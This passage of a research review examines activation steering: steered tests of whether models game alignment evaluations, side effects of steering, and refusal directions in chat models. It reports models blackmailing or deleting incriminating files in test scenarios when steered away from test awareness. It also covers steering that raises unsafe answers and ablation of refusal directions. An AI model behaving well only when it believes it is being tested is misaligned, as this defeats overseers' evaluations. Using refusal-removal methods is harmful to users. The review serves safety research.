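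As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced talk of testing less than the chosen ones did, and caused no misaligned actions in the main test. This is good evidence that steering with an arbitrary vector of that length does not make the model misbehave, but weaker evidence about the contrast vectors, which varied in length and had no controls built from unrelated pairs. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths informally to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text, which could have favoured the vectors under study.

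Anthropic says the effect could also arise because a vector combines awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, or because the edit damaged the model's reasoning. In one steered response, the model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an action. To check whether the latents matter without steering, Anthropic looked at 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among those that did not mention testing, the latents' natural activations predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

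### The bookshelf vector

In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The controls included a vector from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf", according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

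The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering toward the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to none and to many remarks about being in a test. The team also ran maths and tool-use benchmarks to check that steering wasn't simply impairing the model. Stronger steering did not always produce a larger effect, and one vector could make the model mention testing less often while also reducing blackmail in responses that didn't mention testing.

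It isn't clear why shelves should matter. A vector from one pair of sentences includes every accidental difference between them, since there are no other pairs to average those differences out. GLM-5 may also have been so close to changing its decision in this scenario that steering in many directions would have changed it. In either case, a vector about testing would look effective even if it didn't change the model's view of its situation.

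According to Smith, the team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably show real gaming of evaluations. The team got its own result on a different model and scenario, steering at all layers at once, so that result doesn't refute the findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But random latents can't be used to address the objection, because they are unrelated to how one builds a contrast vector.

### What a developer can conclude

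A steered test measures how the edited model behaves. To treat it as a measure of how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real, a developer has to show that the edit changed that belief and little else. Suppose a vector that suppresses test awareness raises the blackmail rate from 0 to 30 per cent, while 50 vectors built from unrelated pairs and matched by KL divergence produce rates between 0 and 35 per cent. The developer has learned that the model's good behaviour in this scenario is fragile, but almost nothing about the role of test awareness. If none of the 50 vectors raised the rate above 3 per cent, the case that reduced test awareness caused the increase would be much stronger.

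A steered test that finds no misbehaviour is not reassuring by itself, because the vector may have stopped the model from mentioning the test without stopping it from recognising it. Anthropic suspects that some of its latents relate to mentioning a test and others to recognising one. The two can occur separately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found signs of test awareness that the model had not expressed. Steering could also be a clue that the situation is artificial. Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report when they were being steered, and the best detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for new concepts. Those models had special training, so this doesn't show that ordinary models notice steering.

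One way to validate the method is to test it on a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment, and found that a steering vector could make it behave during an evaluation as it would in deployment. This shows the method can work, though a deliberately trained habit may be easier to reveal than one that arose by itself. The direction of the effect can also differ between models, as *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found for compliance with harmful requests, so a developer would need to repeat the controls for each new model.

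Telling the model that the situation is real is not an adequate substitute. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried this on a version of Qwen3.6-27B in a blackmail scenario. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without the statement and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt. But the model had shown little awareness of being tested even without the statement, so the statement had little to change.

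For now, an increase in misbehaviour under steering is best treated as a reason to build more realistic tests, not as an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in use. Outsiders can run the unrelated-pair controls on open models such as GLM-5, but for closed models they need the developer's cooperation. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, has asked for the access to internal activations that such tests require.

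## Measuring side effects

Controls can show that an intended effect depends on the chosen vector, but not what else the edit changed. A vector that makes a model more cautious might also make it wordier or worse at arithmetic. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides what steering should leave unchanged into three groups: fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours on unfamiliar inputs. Testing only the first two groups can miss failures in the third. When Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, the models could keep their general abilities and still refuse ordinary harmful requests, yet become easier to manipulate.

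### What to test

Each test compares the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts.

| What should stay the same | Typical test | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A language model rates the text | Fluent text may ignore the question |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Accuracy on exam questions or maths problems | Multiple-choice scores can hide garbled free text |
| Instruction following | Whether the answer addresses the request and obeys checkable rules | An answer can stay on topic and still be wrong |
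| Safety behaviour | Share of harmful requests answered and of harmless ones refused | A model that refuses everything does perfectly on the first measure |
| Unrelated traits | Ratings of many traits, such as empathy or brevity | The test misses any trait that is not on the list |

A single summary score can also hide side effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering against social stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate bias score did not show this.

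Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE latents related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on two sets of knowledge questions stayed close to normal for all 29 latents between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside this range. In one example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), the model had to complete a sentence about a nurse. With a latent for awareness of gender bias at strength 12, it wrote about men in elementary teaching instead.

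Raising the same latent from −5 to 5 did no harm on those knowledge tests, but it increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a latent about immigrants taking jobs raised it by 3.9. Two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested, though the neutrality latent slightly lowered accuracy on the bias questions.

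Prompting had cross-topic effects too. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold a view on abortion, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16 to 51 per cent depending on the view. Some of the latents' side effects may therefore reflect opinions that go together in the model's training data, and a finer unit of intervention would not necessarily separate those opinions.

### Comparing methods at equal success

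Almost any method looks harmless if it barely works, so a comparison of side effects has to hold the intended effect constant. Suppose two methods produce these invented results:

| Strength | A: gain on target | A: accuracy lost | B: gain on target | B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 point | 1.0 | 3 points |
| 2 | 0.7 | 4 points | 1.5 | 8 points |
| 3 | 1.0 | 9 points | 1.7 | 15 points |

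Method A does a third as much damage as method B at strength 1, but to reach a gain of 1.0, A needs strength 3 and loses 9 points, while B loses 3. A strength value means little on its own, because doubling the length of a vector halves the strength needed for the same edit. The two methods' curves of damage against gain can also cross, so it is best to compare them at several levels of gain.

Many studies test only one intervention strength. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe losses of accuracy and coherence from steering with SAE latents, but acknowledges that a lower strength might have achieved the target behaviour with smaller losses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the same point about target scores measured at a single strength.

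Methods can be matched by their effect or by the damage they do. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which compares compressed versions of a model, finds the strength at which each version reaches a set fraction of its own largest effect, then measures the accuracy lost there. This works if the largest effects are similar, but half of the peak is 0.3 for a method that peaks at 0.6 and 0.8 for one that peaks at 1.6. *How Far Can You Steer?* instead looks for the largest gain possible with a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the worst of three benchmarks, including a margin for statistical error.

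One can also measure side effects inside the model. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines the damage from changing h to h′ as the average of

(f·(h′ − h))²

over the directions f of other concepts. It then minimises this damage while holding the length of h′ and its cosine similarity with the target direction fixed. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) counts how many later latents an edit disturbs, relative to its effect on the logits. These measures are cheaper than generating and rating text, but equal alignment with a direction does not guarantee equal behaviour.

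### Steering compared with prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task, taken from AxBench, is to work a concept into the model's answers. The paper uses 500 concepts and AxBench's 0 to 2 rating of the concept's presence, and it varies the strength of each method that allows it.

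Eleven other measures covered side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, compliance with checkable instructions, knowledge, language understanding, maths, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues divided each change by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results into a composite score. A composite score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 per cent of a scale's range.

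Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a higher composite. The strongest, A-PSR, raised the concept score in the 9B model by 1.30 and the composite by 0.12. Prompting still isn't the best choice for every purpose, because some activation methods reach stronger effects if the user accepts more damage.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Another language model wrote the prompts that none of them beat, one for each concept. A fixed instruction to include the concept, "even if it is not related to the question", had a larger effect in the 9B model but made the answers much less relevant.

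The result does not depend much on the weights given to the measures. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8 per cent of them. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, this share fell to 89 per cent for the 2B model and 92 per cent for the 9B model. A harder problem is that gains and losses can cancel in an average. If steering makes a model refuse fewer requests of every kind, the model answers more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the composite score may hardly change.

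Side effects also grew on unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues built the interventions from English examples and tested them on instructions in four other languages. In the 2B model, HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 on the two-point scale.

### Unit or training?

Yang and colleagues group methods by how they are built. The table below sorts some of them by unit instead and shows results for the 9B model on English instructions. Concept, relevance and fluency are each scored from 0 to 2, and each method runs at the strength that best balanced the three.

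| Method | Unit | Source of the edit | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | None | Another language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference in means | Direction, one layer | Average activations | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | Latent's direction, one layer | Existing SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| ReFT-r1 | Direction, one layer | Training to detect and steer | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
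| HyperSteer | Direction that varies with the input, one layer | Network trained on many concepts | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| S-PSR | Direction with varying strength, one layer | Training to imitate a prompt | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR | As S-PSR, but at every layer | Training to imitate a prompt | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | Subspace of rank 4, four layers | Training on example answers | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
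| AUSteer | Ten selected coordinates | Consistency across pairs | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Four of these methods have almost the same concept gain, between 1.22 and 1.25, so their side effects can be compared at similar levels of success. Three of the four edit a single direction at one layer, yet their loss of relevance ranges from 0.33 to 0.91. LoReFT, which edits a subspace, falls within that range at 0.39. The type of unit therefore explains little of the difference. The training objective and whether the edit adapts to the input seem to matter more.

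Training alone is not enough, however. A vector trained with an ordinary language-modelling loss gained only 0.19 in this model, less than the untrained difference-in-means vector.

The cleanest comparison is between S-PSR and A-PSR, which make the same kind of edit at one layer and at every layer, respectively. A-PSR has a larger effect and smaller losses in both models, so it is better even without matching the strengths of the edits. This may be because spreading an edit over many layers allows a gentler change at each, or because layer 20, the only layer S-PSR edits, is a poor choice. Layer 20 is 77 per cent of the way through the 2B model but only 48 per cent of the way through the 9B model.

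These ratings cover just 50 text concepts and three of the measures. Yang and colleagues also chose the strengths using the evaluation examples, which probably makes every method with a tunable strength look better than it is.

### A map of 67 behaviours

Fixed benchmarks detect only the side effects that someone thought to include. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of many behaviours changes all the others. Their list of 67 includes empathy, thoroughness, use of analogies and detection of harmful intent. They computed difference-in-means vectors for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and built a cross-effect matrix for each model:

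1. Keep the vectors that reliably change their own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models.
2. For each vector, find the widest range of strengths that does not make the text degenerate.
3. Generate four answers at each of five strengths in that range, for 96 prompts of six kinds, from coding problems to borderline harmful requests.
4. Have another language model rate every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.
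5. For each pair of behaviours, fit a line relating the rating to the strength, and average its slope over the prompts.

The rows of the matrix are the steered behaviours and the columns are the measured ones. Multiplying a slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change in the rating. If the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05 and the slope is 3, the rating changes by 0.3 points.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 in a small control. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64 per cent of the variation, so the effects were far from independent. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points.

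Cosine similarity between vectors doesn't predict these side effects well, partly because it is symmetric and the effects are not. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 per cent of pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in held-out effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23 per cent.

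Ong and colleagues' own forecast needs no steered text. They fit a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. Both come from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers, whereas the full matrix takes about 128,000 steered ones. The predicted effect of vector v on a behaviour is

(Wv)·r

For steered behaviours left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect prediction to a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could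 detect well.

The forecast was worse at finding the largest effects than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most. The forecast can help researchers decide what to test, but it can't replace the tests. The ratings are also uncertain. When one author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, only four met the study's standard for agreement.

The matrix does not compare vectors at equal success either, because some vectors change their target behaviour much more than others within their permitted range. Suppose one vector shifts its target behaviour by 2 points and another behaviour by 0.4, while a second vector shifts its target by 0.5 and another behaviour by 0.3. The second vector has the smaller side effect in the matrix, but its side effect per point of intended change is three times as large (0.6 compared with 0.2).

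### When an unrelated vector weakens safety

Some of the most serious side effects come from vectors with no obvious connection to safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studied vectors for traits not explicitly tied to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Li and Kasneci (2026) followed up in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* with vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction). They measured the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over the three traits and seven test conditions.

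| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The averages understate the risk. In Llama, the figure for the worst combination of trait and test rose from 4.7 to 51.2 per cent with the original vectors and fell to 8.3 per cent after the correction.

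The rank-one correction in the last column projects a single direction r out of the steering vector v, leaving v − (v·r)r. Li and Kasneci learn r by gradient descent, with a training objective that rewards refusals of harmful requests and penalises both changes to the intended effect and extra refusals of harmless requests. On average, the corrected vectors had 105 per cent of the original vectors' intended effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. On harmless but borderline requests, they caused at most about 4 percentage points more refusals than the original vectors.

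Removing more dimensions did not help. For the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the changes from the unsteered model were:

| Part removed | Unsafe answers | Intended effect (0 to 10 scale) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.9 points | +1.10 | +0.2 points |
| Rank 1 | −6.8 points | +1.11 | +0.4 points |
| Rank 2 | −8.7 points | +0.49 | +1.0 points |
| Rank 4 | −6.8 points | +0.96 | +0.6 points |
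| Rank 8 | −6.0 points | +0.95 | +0.4 points |

Rank 2 gave the fewest unsafe answers but lost more than half of the intended effect. Ranks 4 and 8 kept more of it, so the difference may come as much from how well the training worked as from the rank. The comparison covers just one vector in one model.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results show that the harm to safety can be changed without losing the intended effect, but they are weaker evidence that r caused the original harm. Subtracting (v·r)r is the same as adding a vector along r, and r was trained to increase refusals. In both Qwen models, the corrected vectors led to fewer unsafe answers than no steering did, so the correction probably adds some caution as well as removing harm.

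Findings also conflict on whether similarity to the refusal direction predicts the danger. Li and Kasneci cite the earlier study as finding that it does, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity and the measured effect on refusal. The two results may be compatible, because Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests and did not test resistance to manipulation. Either way, a low cosine similarity does not justify skipping a safety test.

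### Changing the representation first

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, try to reduce side effects by changing the part of the model that receives the edit. STR stands for supervised transcoder replacement. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but instead of rebuilding an activation, it takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output through a large set of mostly inactive latents. Yu and colleagues put a transcoder in place of one MLP block and train it together with a temporary steering vector. The training has three aims:

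- With steering on, the model should show more of the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its answers to harmful requests should match the original model's.
- With steering off, all of its outputs should match the original model's.

They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and compute new steering vectors by standard methods, using 256 of the latents. The target was again corrigibility, measured by the probability of choosing the corrigible answer. The safety test used 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets that played no part in the training. These are the results for vectors trained only on the target:

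| Model and condition | Corrigible answer | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no steering | 77.1% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, steered | 79.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B, steered after replacement | 79.6% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 76.7% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered | 74.1% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steered after replacement | 84.7% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, no steering | 73.2% | 10.9% |
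| Gemma-3-12B, steered | 82.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, steered after replacement | 84.1% | 12.9% |

In Gemma-3-4B, the target scores before and after replacement are nearly equal, so the drop in the rate of unsafe answers from 42.5 to 14.4 per cent was measured at nearly equal success. But every steered condition used a strength of 2. At that strength, the original vector gained less than 3 points on the target and nearly quadrupled the rate of unsafe answers. A lower strength might have been almost as effective and much safer.

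The replacement also changes the model before any steering. In Gemma-3-12B, the replacement alone raised the target score from 73.2 to 78.2 per cent, nearly half of the total gain. Although the final steering vectors had no safety objective, the replacement had already been trained on harmful requests. The experiment has no control in which an ordinary MLP block gets the same training, or in which a transcoder gets no safety training. The benefit could therefore come entirely from the supervision rather than the sparse latents. Yu and colleagues tested safety but not fluency or knowledge, so side effects may have moved to behaviours that the training did not protect.

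### How directly these studies compare units

Few studies set out to compare the side effects of different units, and those that do usually vary something besides the unit. *AbsTopK* (2025) compared difference-in-means vectors with latents from several kinds of SAE, measuring both safety and general knowledge. Its own type of SAE consistently preserved more knowledge than the difference in means, but sometimes improved safety slightly less, so part of its advantage could come from a weaker steering effect.

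*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses an SAE to measure the effects of steering vectors, then builds vectors that activate a chosen latent with few other effects. These vectors balanced steering effect and coherence better than either a contrast vector or the latent's own direction. All three are single directions, so the improvement came from the choice of direction.

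In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the subspace method uses different layers, token positions and training examples from the single-direction methods. The SAE methods all use existing decoder directions without further training, while the best direction methods are trained for each concept. None of the larger studies described here compares whole attention heads with directions or latents on a broad set of side effects. The earlier evidence that steering heads preserves output quality better, and that higher ranks can make text incoherent, comes from narrower tests.

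To isolate the effect of the unit, a researcher would train a direction, a subspace, a set of latents and a set of heads on the same examples, with the same objective and amount of tuning, and apply each at the same layers and token positions. The researcher would then vary the strength of each intervention and compare all the side effects at several levels of success on new inputs, matched across the interventions.

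Ablation needs a similar comparison, but its usual form has no strength to vary. Removing only a fraction β of the component along a direction d, h′ = h − β(h·d)d, would make the strength adjustable. The same fraction could apply to a latent's contribution or a head's output.

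## Refusal studied with four different units

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusals are easy to recognise in text, which makes them a popular test case in interpretability research. Researchers have studied them using single directions, cones containing many directions, SAE latents and whole components. Their conclusions about what refusal depends on range from one direction to several independent mechanisms, even though they often studied similar models and requests.

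### One direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose one difference-in-means direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. Projecting it out sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse 100 harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

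They concluded that the direction mediates refusal and is necessary and sufficient for it. But their tests don't show that it is the only such direction. Suppose a harmful request puts a model in the state (1, 1), a harmless one puts it in the state (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two entries add up to more than 1.5. Projecting out the first axis leaves (0, 1), so the model complies with the harmful request. Adding 2 along the first axis to the harmless state gives (2, 0), so the model refuses the harmless request. The first axis therefore passes both tests, as do the second axis and every direction between the two.

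In an unedited Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that activations align much more closely with the direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They also found that the eight attention heads that write most strongly to the direction normally attend to the user's instruction. These findings suggest that the model itself uses the direction to carry information about the request.

It is less clear what that information is. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and note that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it, so a model could stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small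 Language Models* (2026) finds that, in the small model it examines, the refusal direction breaks down into several SAE latents, and only one of them writes the opening token that carries the causal effect. A refusal direction may therefore partly control how the answer begins.

### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their training objective rewards a direction for inducing refusal when added and suppressing it when removed, and penalises changes to the answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination

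r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular, have length 1, and each control refusal. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would push against refusal. In two dimensions, the cone is a quarter of the plane, like the set of directions between the two axes in the example above.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions increased, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore the dimension of the largest cones that still mostly worked, and it depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

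Different directions in the Gemma cone also seemed to work on different prompts. Trying a few of them on each prompt suppressed refusal more often than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction. With many attempts, the randomness of sampling mattered more than the choice of direction.

A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. In the two-dimensional example, a quarter of the plane controls refusal, but the later part of the model reads only one quantity, the sum of the entries. Any direction that changes this sum enough will work. Real models may have several such readouts, but finding a cone doesn't establish this.

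Training the directions on the model's output has the same problem described earlier for distributed alignment search, that the edit may open a route the model doesn't normally use. This can happen with ablation as well as patching. In the toy network by Makelov and colleagues, the state is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. With x = 5, projecting out the direction halfway between the first two axes gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0. The direction looks necessary, although the first entry never affects the output and the second is normally zero. The penalty for changing answers to harmless requests makes some unwanted effects less likely, but it doesn't rule out this one on harmful requests.

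In the 2024 study, removing the difference-in-means direction left most general abilities intact but consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA. Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions instead, which reduced this loss by about 40 per cent on average. Part of the loss therefore came from how the direction was estimated, not from suppressing refusal itself.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

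Projecting out a direction v doesn't immediately change the state's coordinate along any perpendicular direction r, but it can change that coordinate after the next block. Suppose the state has a coordinate of 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next block adds half of the coordinate along v to the coordinate along r. Without an edit, the coordinate along r rises to 2. If an experimenter first projects out v, it stays at 1, so removing v has weakened r even though the two directions are perpendicular.

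Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then removed each in turn. In both cases, the later activations aligned less closely with the other direction.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

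cos(h, r) = cos(h with v ablated, r)

cos(h, v) = cos(h with r ablated, v)

Here "h with v ablated" is the state the model reaches when v is projected out at every layer, so the comparison includes any resulting changes in the intervening blocks' outputs. The training penalises the squared difference between the two sides of each equation. This makes the directions approximately independent on the harmful instructions and at the token position tested.

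The search found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another, and that affected refusal more than random vectors did. Directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed refusal more often, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not have this benefit.

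Wollschläger and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of multiple independent mechanisms. The results do show that the directions are not just different estimates of one direction. But representational independence concerns only how strongly the activations express each direction, so it doesn't show that later layers use each one separately. In the earlier example, removing either axis leaves the other's coordinate unchanged, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one, yet the model makes its decision from a single sum.

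Another limitation is that Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions to produce the same target responses, which they generated by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may make it harder to find fully distinct mechanisms.

They also checked whether changes to the prompt can affect one of the independent directions. Text optimised to do this greatly reduced how strongly the activations expressed the direction, so a prompt alone can move activations along it. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so the text may have changed the model's behaviour in some other way. It is also unclear how much this direction contributes to refusals of ordinary requests.

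### Different kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts ask for something harmful, while others are ambiguous, require abilities the model lacks or treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). Another set covers over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests.

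In Gemma-2-9B, the difference-in-means directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling error can't explain these differences, since directions computed from different samples of the same type of request had average similarities above 0.97.

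A cosine of 0.5 is also weak evidence that two types of refusal share a component, because the similarity could come from the shared comparison group. Most of the directions are computed by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts drawn from the same pool. If the averages for two types of refusal and for the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5.

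The table shows three results for some of these types in Gemma. The middle column gives the most common explanation when the model refused harmful requests while steered along that type's direction. The last column gives the share of originally refused prompts that the model still refused after a safety direction was removed.

| Type of request | Cosine with general safety direction | Main explanation when steered | Still refused without a safety direction |
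|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | Lacks the ability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | Request unclear (76%) | 34% |
| Has no definite answer | 0.31 | Lacks the ability (92%) | 45% |
| Needs unsupported abilities | 0.30 | Lacks the ability (100%) | 45% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | Safety or ethics (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | Safety or ethics (72%) | 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | Safety or ethics (100%) | 6% |

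Removing the safety direction eliminated more than half of the refusals in the first four rows too, so those refusals depend partly on that direction and partly on something else. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B gave similar but less uniform results, still refusing between 11 and 49 per cent of these four types of request. However, the experimenters chose those prompts because Gemma refused them, so the percentages for the other two models don't measure how much refusal fell.

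### One knob, several styles

Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse almost everything, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues conclude that steering acts as a single control knob for refusal. But two directions can look identical at high strength because both have reached the maximum refusal rate.

The curves differ at moderate strengths. At one such strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts under every direction, but it refused anywhere from 38 to 82 per cent of harmless ones. Much of this seems to be because some directions need a stronger edit to have the same effect. With the direction for help with crimes, Gemma refused 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. With the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, it refused 100 and 66 per cent at twice the strength. That supports the idea of a shared trade-off,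 although the refusal rates on harmful prompts are too close to the maximum for a precise comparison.

The directions do affect how the model refuses. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma gave a safety-related refusal with some directions, while with others it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal anything, or that it didn't understand the question. This control over style was weaker in the other models. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, Gemma's refusals were mostly capability-based, but Llama and Qwen most often cited safety.

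The topics of the prompts used to compute each direction don't fully explain the differences in refusal style. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the topic the same. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests that exceed the model's abilities, capability-based refusals rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Most of the measured changes were small, however. Three rewrites toward safety raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites had no clear effect.

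Adding any of the 11 directions was enough to induce refusal, but none was necessary for most of Gemma's refusals. When removed, ten of them eliminated at most 4 per cent of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, and the other eliminated 14 per cent. This doesn't prove that each type of refusal has its own mechanism, because the effect of removing a direction depends heavily on how one estimates it. Two directions estimated from different selections of prompts in the same safety dataset eliminated 2 and 76 per cent of Gemma's refusals.

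The strongest evidence for a shared component comes from directions estimated from a mixture of prompts, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on the size of the effect. The main text gives 81 per cent for Gemma and attributes it to sampling from all 11 sets in turn. The appendix gives an average of 46 per cent for that procedure with 33 prompts, and lists 81 per cent as the best result from a different selection.

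### Shared and specialised latents

SAE latents may explain why different directions have similar effects. Joad and colleagues ranked latents by how much more often they were active just before the model's reply on refused prompts than on answered ones. For each type of refusal, they then steered with the average decoder direction of the top ten latents. Stronger steering generally made Gemma refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, while steering with random sets of latents had much weaker and less consistent effects.

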